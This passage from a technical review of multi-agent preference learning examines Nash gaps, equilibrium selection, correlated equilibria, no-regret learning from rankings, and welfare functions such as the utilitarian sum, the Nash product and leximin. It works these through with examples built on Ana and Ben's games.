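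The accuracy of the reward models doesn't settle whether more varied data improves them either. Zhang and colleagues report the mean squared error between predicted and true rewards at each step, after standardising both, which equals $2(1 - \rho)$ when the correlation between them is $\rho$. For the Diversified data, the errors imply correlations of 0.78 in Spread, 0.41 in Reference, 0.27 in Tag and −0.02 in Overcooked. In Overcooked, the most accurate rewards by this measure came from Pure-Expert (a correlation of 0.14), which gave the worst return. Zhang and colleagues note that the measure penalises confusion between cooking and serving, which hardly affects a play's total reward. That is a fair defence of the reward model, but it also means the measure can't show that more varied data improved it.

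Leaving out the smoothness penalty lowered the return by 1.4 in Spread and 3.0 in Reference. It made no real difference in Overcooked and raised the return by 1.9 in Tag. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over the ten runs, the gain in Tag is about five standard errors and unlikely to be chance. The gain also fits the fact that Tag's rewards are sudden, while the penalty favors smooth ones.

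The smoothness penalty may have improved results in Spread and Reference by making the rewards easier to train on. It doesn't seem to have helped by fitting the labels better. At the default strength of 1, the reward model fitted the labels slightly worse than with no penalty in Spread, Reference and Tag. A strength of 0.001 gave a slightly better fit than either the default or no penalty.

### What a team's return can test

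The learner faces no serious conflict of interest in any of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues describe as common general-sum games. Spread, Reference and Overcooked are team tasks. Tag would be a contest if the prey were learning too, but Zhang and colleagues use a fixed, pretrained prey, which makes the game a cooperative task for the three pursuers.

The training method also treats the players as a team. It uses a value-decomposition network, which estimates a value for each player's action and adds these estimates to get a team value. The players maximise the sum of everyone's predicted rewards, so the algorithm doesn't check whether any one player would gain by deviating. It also lacks the optimism about deviations that the theorem's algorithm relies on.

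In theory, players who maximise a summed reward don't need unilateral coverage, because they can be treated as a single agent that chooses a joint action, and for a single agent it is enough to cover the best policy. Expert-only data can still fail in practice, because the learner infers rewards from differences between plays and experts' plays may differ very little. Varied data would help with this even with only one player. The experiments therefore provide evidence about the value of variety, but not about the theorem's reason for it.

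Return is a reasonable measure for a team. If every player receives the team's reward and the team is within 1 point of the highest possible return, no player can gain more than 1 point by deviating. But a team can have a low return even when no player can gain by deviating. If meeting at one café is worth 10 to both Ana and Ben and meeting at the other is worth 1, meeting at the worse café is an equilibrium because neither gains by switching cafés alone.

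When players' interests conflict, a high return doesn't imply a small Nash gap. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation would score best on total return, even if the task was to find an equilibrium.

### One teacher per agent

In MAGPIE, a method by Mu and colleagues, each agent's teacher compares short segments of play by how well the agent contributed to the common goal. MAGPIE fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each teacher's labels, sums the predicted rewards, and trains the agents on the total with QMIX, a standard method for cooperative teams. QMIX combines the agents' individual value estimates into a team estimate that never falls when an individual estimate rises, so each agent can choose its own best action without consulting the others.

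They prove that a joint policy that maximises the sum is a Nash equilibrium for the true team reward. The proof relies on assumptions that connect the teachers' preferences to the team's goal:

- When one agent changes its policy and the others keep theirs, its teacher prefers the result exactly when the team's expected return rises.
- The team reward is a function of the agents' individual rewards.
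- When a change that its teacher prefers raises one agent's own return, the gain is larger than the other agents' combined loss.

The first assumption makes the game an ordinal potential game, the class for which Barakat proves that play converges to equilibria. The third is what justifies adding the rewards. In symbols, if agent $i$ changes its policy and the play changes from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, it requires

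$$R_i(\sigma') - R_i(\sigma) > \sum_{j \neq i} \left[R_j(\sigma) - R_j(\sigma')\right].$$

Ana and Ben's game violates this condition. If Ana defects from mutual cooperation, she gains 2 and Ben loses 3. If Ben is defecting and Ana defects too, she gains 1 and he loses 4. In both cases Ana prefers the change, but their total payoff falls.

Adding the rewards gives both players the same reward, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Each player then does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. The two reward models may have correctly learned that Ana and Ben each gain by defecting, but the sum also subtracts the other player's loss from that gain. Adding the rewards therefore removes the conflict before training starts. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the resulting cooperative game, and it is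 stable in the original game only if the players care about the total.

The theorem also requires the rewards to be on comparable scales. Mu and colleagues show that enough labels determine each agent's reward function up to a positive scale and a constant, but their analysis of estimation error uses the same scale for every agent. If one agent gains 2 from a change and another loses 1.5, the total rises by 0.5, but it appears to fall by 1 if the learner overestimates the second agent's rewards by a factor of two. Estimation errors also accumulate over time. Their bound on what an agent could gain by deviating is $2n\varepsilon_r/(1-\gamma)$, where $n$ is the number of agents, $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error in a predicted reward and $\gamma$ is the factor used to discount rewards at each step. With three agents and their setting of $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 600 times the largest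 reward error.

To encourage the third assumption, the reward models' loss includes an extra term that penalises a model when the agent's preferred segment has a lower predicted total reward for the team. This may correct occasional errors in a cooperative task, but in Ana and Ben's game it would push the learned rewards away from the true ones, because Ana really does prefer an outcome with a lower total.

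### How well the teachers' labels worked

Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE on Spread, a simulated phone factory, and Reference, a task in which one agent tells another where to go. In the factory, three agents run the stages of a production line and choose how fast to work. The team earns 0.5 for each finished phone and loses reward when tasks overflow a stage's buffer or machines use energy. Every 500 training iterations, each teacher labelled 300 pairs of segments that were 3 to 20 steps long.

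The teachers were hand-written rules that already took the other agents' interests into account. In the factory, the first stage's teacher lowers its score when the second stage's buffer overflows. A real manager of the first stage, paid only for output, might let that buffer overflow. The rules exclude this conflict of interest, which would make the task general-sum.

Over five runs, MAGPIE's learning curves were close to those of QMIX trained on the true team reward, though in Spread it learned slightly more slowly and finished slightly lower. Its performance in Spread stayed close to QMIX's as the number of agents varied from three to six, and training took at most about 1% longer. This is good evidence that separate evaluators who share a goal can replace a team reward.

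MAGPIE also outperformed two methods that use one label for the whole team, but the comparison favours MAGPIE. Mu and colleagues simulated an overloaded human judge by giving those methods a random team label whenever the agents' own labels conflicted. If any disagreement counts as a conflict, the labels of three agents with unrelated preferences would conflict 75% of the time. A judge who added up the agents' scores would have been a stronger baseline.

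Removing the extra loss term barely changed the results. Mu and colleagues explain that violations of the third assumption are naturally rare in fully cooperative tasks. Their experiments therefore hardly test what happens when the assumption fails.

### Human labels, conflict and the Nash gap

Other work on preference learning with several agents also concentrates on teams. In *DPM* (2024), Kang, Lee and Yun asked language models to compare plays of the combat game StarCraft and to judge individual agents' contributions. This improved performance when rewards were sparse. *O-MAPL* used labels from rules and language models on StarCraft and simulated robots. Liu, Li and colleagues studied teams of language models that shared one objective.

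Some experiments measure distance from equilibrium, but without learning a reward function for each player. Liu, Chen and colleagues simulated rankings of actions in random two-player general-sum games and measured how far play was from a coarse correlated equilibrium. In language-model training, *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses a similar measure, but its game is constant-sum and based on a single shared preference.

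Studies with people suggest that simulated labels are too optimistic. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared a single robot's movements. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the movement with the lower total reward because the other looked clumsy, even though the screen displayed both totals. The sample was small, but these labels contradicted the simulations' assumption that people judge by total reward. Training people to judge this way may not solve the problem. In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, people trained to judge by total reward produced labels that led to comparatively poor reward functions. Training people to judge by regret worked better.

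*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) comes closer to studying conflicting interests. It compares 526 possible utility functions, including ones with altruism, envy and guilt, as explanations of how people divide payoffs between themselves and others. But the task excludes strategic reasoning within a round by design, so it doesn't show how people would label plays of a game in which others respond to their choices.

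As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to use human labels to learn a separate reward function for each of several players with conflicting interests and then measure the Nash gap of the resulting policies. The same test with simulated labels in a Markov game would be much cheaper, but it does not seem to have been published either.

### The experiment that is missing

A first test could use games small enough to calculate the Nash gap exactly. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) includes suitable games, such as a congestion game and a three-player public-goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone. Its learners observe rewards, but an experimenter could hide these and supply simulated preference labels instead. If two players mainly need to coordinate, the outcome with the highest total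 reward may also be an equilibrium, so a learner that just adds up the players' rewards could pass the test. That learner would fail in a public-goods game where each player gains by contributing less, because the outcome with the highest total is not an equilibrium there.

The experimenter would compare datasets of equal size that contain:

- equilibrium play only
- equilibrium play and unilateral deviations
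- equilibrium play and plays of similar quality in which several players deviate at once
- a broad mixture of all joint actions.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments did not include the third dataset, which is the control. If unilateral coverage matters for the reason the theory gives, the second dataset should produce a clearly smaller Nash gap than the third.

The experimenter would train two learners on each dataset, one to minimise the estimated Nash gap and the other to maximise the summed rewards. They would report both the Nash gap and the total return under the true rewards, because a learner can do well on one and badly on the other, as in Ana and Ben's game.

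In larger games, nobody can calculate the best deviation exactly, so an experimenter can freeze every learned policy but one and train a new policy for the remaining player on its true reward, as Littman did when he trained an opponent to beat his soccer player. The new policy's gain over the old one is a lower bound on what that player could gain by deviating, since training may miss the best policy. In Tag, this would mean giving the prey its own labels and reward function, then training a new prey against the learned pursuers and new pursuers against the learned prey.

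With human labels, the true rewards are harder to establish. Paying participants according to the game gives each outcome a known monetary value, but people may also care about fairness or about one another's payoffs. The experimenter could therefore have each participant play against the others' learned policies and choose between their own learned policy and several alternatives. If participants regularly switch, the policies aren't an equilibrium for them, even if switching wouldn't earn them more money. The same test would work for language-model agents that negotiate for different people, with each person choosing whether to replace their agent's strategy while the other agents keep theirs.

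## Which equilibrium should the learner aim for?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that aims for an equilibrium returns mutual defection even if it estimates Ana's and Ben's rewards perfectly. An equilibrium only guarantees that neither player can gain by deviating alone.

The learner needs that guarantee only when the players remain free to deviate. If they act independently and understand the game, an equilibrium is a reasonable prediction of what they will do. If people can replace the agents that act for them, nobody has a reason to do so under an equilibrium. But if one operator controls both agents, or if Ana and Ben can sign a binding contract, aiming for an equilibrium wastes reward, because the operator or contract could make both sides cooperate. Even when the learner does need an equilibrium, it may have to choose among several.

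### Equilibria that favour different players

In the game of Chicken, Ana and Ben drive towards each other, and each can yield or dare. The table gives Ana's reward first.

| | Ben yields | Ben dares |
|---|---|---|
| Ana yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ana dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. The game therefore has an equilibrium in which only Ana dares and another in which only Ben does. In a third equilibrium, both randomise. If Ben yields with probability $q$, Ana expects $6q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 4q$ from yielding and $7q$ from daring. These are equal when $q = 2/3$, and by symmetry Ana also yields with probability $2/3$. Each player then expects 4.67, and the probability that both dare at once is $1/9$.

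All three equilibria have a Nash gap of zero, so the gap can't rank them. The learned rewards show that Ana prefers the equilibrium in which she dares and Ben prefers the one in which he does, but they don't determine whose preference should count for more. Choosing an equilibrium requires either a social welfare function, which the next section covers, or a convention that the players already follow.

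Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem. As Roughgarden explains in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), each player gets the same expected reward in every equilibrium of such a game.

A learner with no rule for choosing among equilibria still ends up selecting one. Zhang and colleagues' theoretical algorithm returns the policy with the smallest upper bound on its Nash gap, and this bound is larger where the data are sparse. Suppose a dataset of Chicken lacks the outcome in which only Ben dares but covers every other outcome well. The bound is then close to zero for the equilibrium in which only Ana dares, but large for the other two equilibria, which both involve the missing outcome. The algorithm would therefore choose the equilibrium that gives Ana 7 and Ben 2, simply because of this gap in the data.

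Choosing separately can leave every agent worse off. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated a version of Chicken in which each of two agents assumed the other would respond optimally to its action. Each expected that daring would make the other yield, so both dared in every round and received the worst payoff in the game.

### Coordinating through private instructions

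A trusted mediator, like the moderator in Alanqary and colleagues' work, can coordinate the players by drawing a joint action from an announced distribution $\rho$ and privately telling each player their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying when the others obey:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[r_i(\mathbf{a}) \mid a_i\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[r_i(a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i}) \mid a_i\right] \quad \text{for every player } i, \text{ instruction } a_i \text{ and alternative } a_i'.$$

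In Chicken, suppose the mediator gives probability 1/3 to each outcome except the one in which both dare. Ana can work out the following from her own instruction:

| Ana's instruction | What Ben has been told | Ana's reward if she obeys | Ana's reward if she disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Yield, for certain | 7 | 6 |
| Yield | Yield or dare, equally likely | (6 + 2)/2 = 4 | (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 |

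She obeys in both cases, and so does Ben, because the game is symmetric. Each expects (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, compared with 4.67 when they randomise independently, and they never both dare. The mediator can do slightly better by having both yield half the time and splitting the other half equally between the two outcomes where only one player dares. Each player then expects 5.25, which gives the highest total payoff of any correlated equilibrium, but a player told to yield is indifferent between obeying and daring.

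The instructions have to be private. If Ana learned that Ben had also been told to yield, she would dare and get 7 instead of 6. When everyone can see the signal, it can only select among the Nash equilibria. Roughgarden gives the example of a traffic light, which sends one driver through while the other waits. In Ana and Ben's version of Chicken, a fair light would give each of them 4.5 on average.

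A mediator can't rescue them in the prisoner's dilemma, because each would still defect when told to cooperate.

A coarse correlated equilibrium requires less, because players can only opt out before receiving an instruction, by committing to one fixed action:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[r_i(\mathbf{a})\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[r_i(a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i})\right] \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and fixed action } a_i'.$$

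With two actions per player, this is equivalent to the previous condition, because committing to one action changes what a player does only when the instruction would have been the other. With more actions, a coarse correlated equilibrium can include behaviour that no sensible player would choose. Suppose meeting at either of two cafés is worth 10 to both Ana and Ben, and each café has a quick route and a slow route that reduces the payoff by 1. The mediator tosses a coin to pick a café and sends both players there by the slow route, so each gets 9. If Ana opts out and always takes the quick route to one café, she finds Ben there only half the time and gets 5 on average. So the plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though it uses only dominated actions.

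It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because Ana would take the quick route once she knew which café to go to. Anyone relying on a coarse correlated equilibrium therefore has to explain why the players would still follow their instructions after seeing them.

### The difficulty of computing a Nash equilibrium

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Researchers accept correlated and coarse correlated equilibria mainly because they are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

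A direct way to find a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is to guess which actions each player uses with positive probability. For each guess, linear programming, a fast and standard method, can find probabilities that form an equilibrium or show that there are none. There are nine possible guesses with two actions per player, about a million with 10, and about a trillion with 20.

Cleverer algorithms exist, but nobody has found one that is fast for every game, and there is strong evidence that none exists. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes PPAD, roughly, as the class of search problems that must have a solution for the same combinatorial reason that every game has an equilibrium. "Complete" means that a fast algorithm for this problem would yield fast algorithms for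 the whole class. The term "NP-complete" doesn't apply because it describes yes-or-no questions, and the answer to whether a game has an equilibrium is always yes. The two-player case was the last to be proved. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts that Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved completeness for games with four or more players, and that others soon extended the result to three.

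Accepting an approximate equilibrium helps only partly. According to Roughgarden, finding one in a general two-player game still appears to take time that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of actions. He also explains that if each player starts out knowing only their own rewards, no learning process can quickly reach even an approximate Nash equilibrium in every game, because the players would have to exchange too much information.

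A central learner with a reward model for every player avoids the communication problem but still has to compute an equilibrium. This difficulty applies to Zhang and colleagues' theoretical algorithm. If the data determined the game exactly, minimising the algorithm's upper bound would amount to finding a Nash equilibrium, so a method that minimised it quickly in every game would solve the hard problem of computing one. The difficulty also makes equilibrium a weaker prediction of how players will behave, since they may not find one in a reasonable time either.

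These are worst-case results, and many particular games are easy. Two-player zero-sum games are all easy, because linear programming solves them directly.

Linear programming also finds correlated and coarse correlated equilibria of general-sum games. The unknowns are the probabilities of the joint actions, and each incentive condition is linear in them. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomise independently, so the probability of each joint action must be the product of the players' separate probabilities, and this constraint is not linear. With six players and five actions each, a coarse correlated equilibrium involves 15,625 probabilities and 30 incentive conditions, which an ordinary computer can handle. The same program can find the equilibrium with the highest total reward if the learner knows the rewards for every outcome.

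### How players can learn an equilibrium

The linear program becomes impractical as the number of players grows, because the number of outcomes grows exponentially. No-regret learning avoids listing the outcomes. In round $t$ of a repeated game, each player chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{\eta_t \bar{r}_t(a)},$$

where $\bar{r}_t(a)$ is the average reward that $a$ would have earned in the earlier rounds, and $\eta_t$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{t}$. Players therefore experiment at first and gradually concentrate on the actions that would have done well.

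A player's average regret is the average reward of the best fixed action in hindsight minus the average reward the player received. Roughgarden shows that under this rule, average regret falls to $\varepsilon$ after a number of rounds proportional to $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of actions. Halving the regret takes four times as many rounds, but squaring the number of actions only doubles the number of rounds.

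If every player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, no player could have gained more than $\varepsilon$ per round by committing to one action throughout. The empirical distribution of joint play therefore meets the definition of an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, even though no player needed to know the others' rewards.

The result applies to the joint record, not to each player's own frequencies. Suppose Ana and Ben take turns daring in Chicken. Each averages 4.5, more than the 4 from always yielding or the 3.5 from always daring, so neither has any regret. If each player instead tosses their own coin to choose between daring and yielding, their individual frequencies stay the same, but they dare at the same time in a quarter of rounds. Their average falls to 3.75, and each could gain 0.25 by always yielding. In a two-player zero-sum game, the separate frequencies would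 form an approximate Nash equilibrium, but in a general-sum game the players may need a shared signal. Software agents could use a common random seed, but the people behind them would have to trust whoever issued it.

Low regret doesn't rule out plans like the slow routes, but this rule avoids them. With rewards divided by 10 to fit a scale from −1 to 1, the slow route to a café always earns 0.1 less than the quick one. After 10,000 rounds, the rule would choose the slow route about 1/22,000 as often as the quick one.

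The guarantees above are for one-step games. We can treat a Markov game as a one-step game in which each action is a complete policy, but ten states with five actions each give almost ten million deterministic policies. A later section describes an algorithm that uses preference data to aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium.

### Learning from rankings instead of rewards

No-regret learning normally requires numerical rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues replace them with rankings. In each round, a platform proposes strategies, and each player ranks some or all of their own actions by how well each would do against the other players. The platform uses these rankings to update the strategies.

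The rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. The probability of a ranking $\sigma$ of $K$ actions is

$$P(\sigma) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(\sigma_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{l=k}^{K} e^{r(\sigma_l)/\tau}},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the action in place $k$, $r$ is its reward, and $\tau$ is a temperature that measures noise. The player fills first place by a noisy choice among all the actions, second place by a noisy choice among the rest, and so on. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model with $b = 1/\tau$.

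Liu, Chen and colleagues consider two kinds of ranking. A customer who uses a platform once can only rank options by their current rewards, but a customer who returns and remembers earlier visits can rank them by their average rewards so far.

Rankings based on current rewards may not reveal which action is better on average, even when the rankings are noisy. The proof uses two environments with $\tau = 0.1$. In the first, action A is worse than B by 0.5 with probability 4/13 and better by 0.15 otherwise, so it is worse by 0.05 on average. In the second, A is worse by 0.02 in about 58% of rounds and better by 0.1 in the rest, so it is better by 0.03 on average. Rankings put A first 57% of the time in both environments, so no number of rankings can distinguish them. A learner that chooses A in a fraction $x$ of rounds loses $0.05x$ per round in the first environment and $0.03(1-x)$ in the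 second. The best compromise is $x = 3/8$, where the learner loses about 0.019 per round in either environment, however long play continues.

Average-reward rankings avoid this problem because the players do the averaging, but they create another when there is almost no noise. Suppose A has a large lead over B, and then B starts to earn more. A noiseless ranking keeps A first until B catches up, so the learner can't see the lead shrinking. Liu, Chen and colleagues prove that average regret can then fail to shrink at any useful rate. Over $T$ rounds, this happens when $\tau$ is at most about $1/(T \log T)$ if players rank all their actions, and already at about $1/\log T$ if they rank only the proposed ones.

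When $\tau$ is a positive constant, average regret can approach zero under the following conditions, where "total change" means the sum of the round-to-round changes in the rewards.

| Basis of the ranking | Players rank all actions | Players rank only proposed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward | Total change grows more slowly than $T$ | Total change grows more slowly than $T$ |
| Average reward so far | No limit on change | Total change grows more slowly than $T^{1/3}$ |

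In a game, the expected reward for each of a player's actions changes only when the other players change their strategies. If everyone uses an algorithm that adjusts its strategy slowly enough, these rewards also change slowly, and average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

The algorithms estimate rewards from the rankings. They count how often recent rankings put an action above a reference action, take the log-odds of that frequency and multiply by $\tau$, which is assumed to be known. Including older rankings reduces the noise, but those rankings may reflect outdated rewards.

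The number of rankings needed is a practical obstacle. For ten actions with stable rewards between −1 and 1 and $\tau = 1$, the error bound requires about 128,000 rankings to estimate every reward to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. That bound is pessimistic, and an ordinary statistical calculation suggests a few thousand, but even this is a lot for one person to provide. Players who rank all their actions also have to judge how well each action would do on average against opponents who may be randomising.

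Liu, Chen and colleagues simulated random games in which each player had ten actions and play lasted ten million rounds. They tried temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2, and estimated rewards from windows of 50,000 to 150,000 rounds. In every setting, the most that any player could gain by committing to a fixed action fell over time. They reported results for the best-performing hyperparameters in each setting, so the results probably look somewhat better than those from a first attempt would.

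Another experiment used rankings to choose which of four language models should answer a user's prompts. A reward model scored the answers in place of a person, and average regret again fell. This tests the learning method on realistic text, but it doesn't test equilibrium learning because there is only one decision-maker. In further single-learner simulations, regret stayed low even when rewards changed faster than the theory for average-reward rankings allows.

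A learner that uses rankings also gives up control over which equilibrium the players reach. Like labels on a player's own deviations, these rankings don't show how well off the player is overall. In Chicken, a platform using them could steer play to an equilibrium without knowing that Ana prefers the one in which she dares.

Noiseless rankings can still be useful in some games. If players rank their actions by average reward, the top action is the best response to how the others have played so far. Always choosing that action is called fictitious play, which dates from 1949. It converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and some others. But Roughgarden describes a general-sum game with three actions per player, found by Lloyd Shapley in 1964, in which it never converges.

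### When people don't maximise expected reward

All these equilibria assume that players evaluate a gamble by its expected reward. Prospect theory, a model based on experiments with people, instead assumes that players compare outcomes with a reference point, give losses more weight than gains, and overweight small probabilities.

Suppose Ana and Ben each regard a payoff of 5 as normal in Chicken and feel a shortfall 2.25 times as strongly as an equal gain, which is a typical estimate. Each is then willing to randomise only if the other yields 82% of the time, up from 67% without loss aversion. The outcomes where one player dares and the other yields remain equilibria because they involve no uncertainty. The correlated equilibrium that pays 5 each also remains, because daring when told to yield now looks even riskier.

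Leclerc shows, in a thesis cited by Waldner and colleagues, that some games have no Nash equilibrium when probabilities are distorted. These games still have an equilibrium in beliefs, a weaker concept that treats the probabilities in a mixed strategy as players' beliefs about one another, so no player has to be willing to randomise. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma remains an equilibrium under either concept.

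Waldner and colleagues also simulated learning agents with these preferences. In a game designed to have no equilibrium for such players, every pair settled on fixed actions that weren't an equilibrium. A pair of ordinary reward maximisers did the same, even though an equilibrium exists for them, so the learning algorithm may be responsible. The study had no human participants.

Preference labels on recorded plays don't show whether a player thinks in this way, because each play has a known outcome. The learner could instead ask Ana to choose between, for example, a certain reward of 3 and a gamble with an even chance of 7 or 0. Someone who maximises expected reward would take the gamble, while someone who regards 5 as normal and dislikes losses this strongly would take the 3.

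## How can the players' preferences be combined?

Choosing an outcome for the group requires a social welfare function, which combines all the players' rewards into one score. The three best-known functions can lead to different choices even when the learner knows the rewards exactly, and each depends on a fact that the learner can't infer from comparisons between recorded plays.

### Three rules, three choices

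The utilitarian sum adds up the players' values:

$$W_{\text{sum}}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} V_i^{\pi}.$$

The Nash product multiplies the players' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each player receives if they don't reach an agreement. Writing $V_i^0$ for player $i$'s disagreement payoff, the product is

$$W_{\text{Nash}}(\pi) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \left(V_i^{\pi} - V_i^0\right),$$

and it applies only to policies that give every player more than $V_i^0$. Leximin chooses the policy whose worst-off player does best. If two policies tie, it compares the second-worst-off players, and so on.

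Suppose a learner has to choose one of three policies for Ana and Ben, without randomising, and each gets 0 if they don't agree.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 10 | **24** | 4 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | **4.5** |

The sum picks A, because moving from B to A gains Ana 4 and loses Ben only 3. The product picks B, because the same move raises Ana's reward by two-thirds but cuts Ben's by three-quarters. Leximin picks C, because the worse-off player gets more there than in A or B.

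The sum, the product and leximin belong to one family of rules. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem that derives this family from six conditions, including that the rule treats all players alike and that moving reward from a better-off player to a worse-off one never lowers the score. The rules differ in a parameter $\alpha$. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the rule adds up the players' rewards raised to the power $\alpha$, so $\alpha = 1$ gives the sum. At $\alpha = 0$ the rule is the product, and as $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches leximin. In the example, the rule picks A when $\alpha$ is above about 0.77, C when it is below about −4.7, and B in between. Choosing $\alpha$ means deciding how much priority the worse-off should have, which is a moral judgement that a learner can't estimate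 from Ana's and Ben's labels.

### What the rules need to know

Comparisons determine a player's rewards only up to a scale and a constant. If Ben's labeller is twice as consistent as the learner assumes, Ben's learned rewards are twice their true size, and the three policies appear to give the players rewards of (10, 2), (6, 8) and (4.5, 9).

| Change | Sum picks | Product picks | Leximin picks |
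|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Ben's learned rewards double | B | B | B |
| Ana's disagreement payoff rises from 0 to 5 | A | A | C |

Doubling Ben's rewards doubles every product, so the policy with the highest product stays the same. But a larger scale gives Ben more weight in the sum, which moves the choice towards policies he likes. Under leximin, it makes him look better off, which moves the choice towards policies Ana likes. If the learner overestimated Ben's rewards by a factor of seven, C, his favourite, would be chosen under the sum, and A, his least favourite, would be chosen under leximin.

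Adding a constant to all of Ben's rewards doesn't change which policy has the highest sum, but it can change which one leximin picks. With an extra 9 for Ben under every policy, leximin would pick A. The policy with the highest product is guaranteed to stay the same only if the learner adds the same constant to Ben's disagreement payoff, which it can't do reliably if nobody has compared disagreement with the recorded plays.

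The last row of the table shows why that payoff matters. If Ana can get 5 on her own, policy A gives gains of 5 and 1, with a product of 5, while policy B gives gains of 1 and 4, with a product of 4. Policy C would leave her worse off than she would be on her own.

The sum therefore needs to know how the players' scales compare, leximin also needs a common zero, and the product needs the disagreement point.

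### Ways to supply the missing facts

One remedy is to normalise, setting each player's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. In the example, policy B then has the highest sum, at 1.13 compared with 1 for each of the others. An argument for this is that it gives each player the same range of influence. But it treats a player with little at stake the same as one with a lot at stake. It also makes the choice depend on outcomes that nobody wants. Suppose a fourth policy gives Ana 4 and Ben −1, which is worse for both than any other policy. Including it stretches Ben's range more than Ana's, and A now has the highest normalised sum. The learner also may not know a player's worst outcome, because players tend to avoid it, so it rarely appears in recorded play.

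The learner can instead assume that all labellers are equally noisy. A 73% majority then implies the same difference in reward for Ana's labels as for Ben's. Zhong and colleagues make this assumption implicitly because they use the Bradley–Terry formula without a noise parameter. But a labeller may be more consistent because they are more careful or the recordings are clearer, not because the player has more at stake. In the example, B has a higher summed reward than A once Ben's labeller is a third more consistent than Ana's.

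Other signals could help separate strength of preference from noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point to the time people take to answer in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of methods for combining people's feedback. A quick answer may indicate a strong preference, but it may also come from an impatient labeller. Payments put preferences on a common scale, money, but if Ana is much richer than Ben, she may offer more than he does for a benefit that matters less to her, and the sum would then favour her.

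For the Nash product, the natural remedy is to have players also compare outcomes with the disagreement outcome, which is what would happen without a deal. Ana could say whether she prefers a given play to walking away. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of her answers estimate her gain over disagreement, multiplied by her unknown noise parameter. That is enough, because a positive multiplier doesn't change which policy maximizes the product. The Nash product is therefore the easiest of the three rules to apply to learned rewards, as long as everyone agrees on the disagreement outcome.

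The objection to the Nash product is that it unfairly rewards bargaining power. When Ana's outside option improved from 0 to 5, the outcome with the highest product changed from B to A, and Ben's reward fell from 4 to 1 although nothing about his own situation had changed. Leximin is the better rule for someone who thinks outcomes should depend on need. The Nash product also gives players a reason to exaggerate their outside options, a problem discussed in a later section.

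### One policy for many parties

Zhong and colleagues prove how much preference data these rules require when one policy serves many people. In their basic model, a system observes a state and takes one action, which gives each of $m$ parties a different reward. Each party labels $n$ pairs of actions, and its rewards are linear in $d$ known features.

Learning hundreds of weights separately for every party would take a lot of labels. Zhong and colleagues assume that every party's weights are a combination of the same few factors, so that $\theta_i = U\alpha_i$. The matrix $U$ describes the $k$ shared factors, and $\alpha_i$ now holds the $k$ numbers particular to party $i$. For example, diners might differ mainly in how much they care about price, spice and distance, even if a restaurant has hundreds of recorded features. The learner estimates $U$ from everyone's labels and $\alpha_i$ from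 party $i$'s own. Unlike a pooled reward function, this model can represent parties with opposite preferences.

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error in each party's weights is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{k^2}{n} + \frac{d k^2 \log d + k \log(m/\delta)}{m n}},$$

compared with $\sqrt{d/n}$ for a party that learns alone. With 1,000 features, five factors and 10,000 parties, the expression under the root is about $42/n$ instead of $1{,}000/n$, so each party needs about 24 times fewer labels to reach the same bound. With only two parties it is about $86{,}000/n$, which is far worse than learning separately. These figures ignore constants, but they suggest that the result is useful for a platform with thousands of users and not for a game with a handful of players.

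The learner chooses the policy that maximises welfare under pessimistic estimates of the rewards. For the Nash product and leximin, it measures each party's reward relative to the reward from that party's worst available action or from a reference policy. The welfare lost is at most proportional to the product of the error above, $m$, and a coefficient $C^*$ that grows as coverage gets worse. Zhong and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of $m C^* \sqrt{k/n}$ for the Nash product, so their bound is within a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$ of the best possible when there are many parties.

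The main difference from learning for a single party is in $C^*$. For one party, and for the utilitarian sum, the data only have to cover the best policy. For the product and leximin, they also have to cover each party's worst action, since that action sets the party's zero point. The factor of $m$ is less informative, because a sum over $m$ parties naturally has about $m$ times the error of a single reward, so the average loss per party need not grow.

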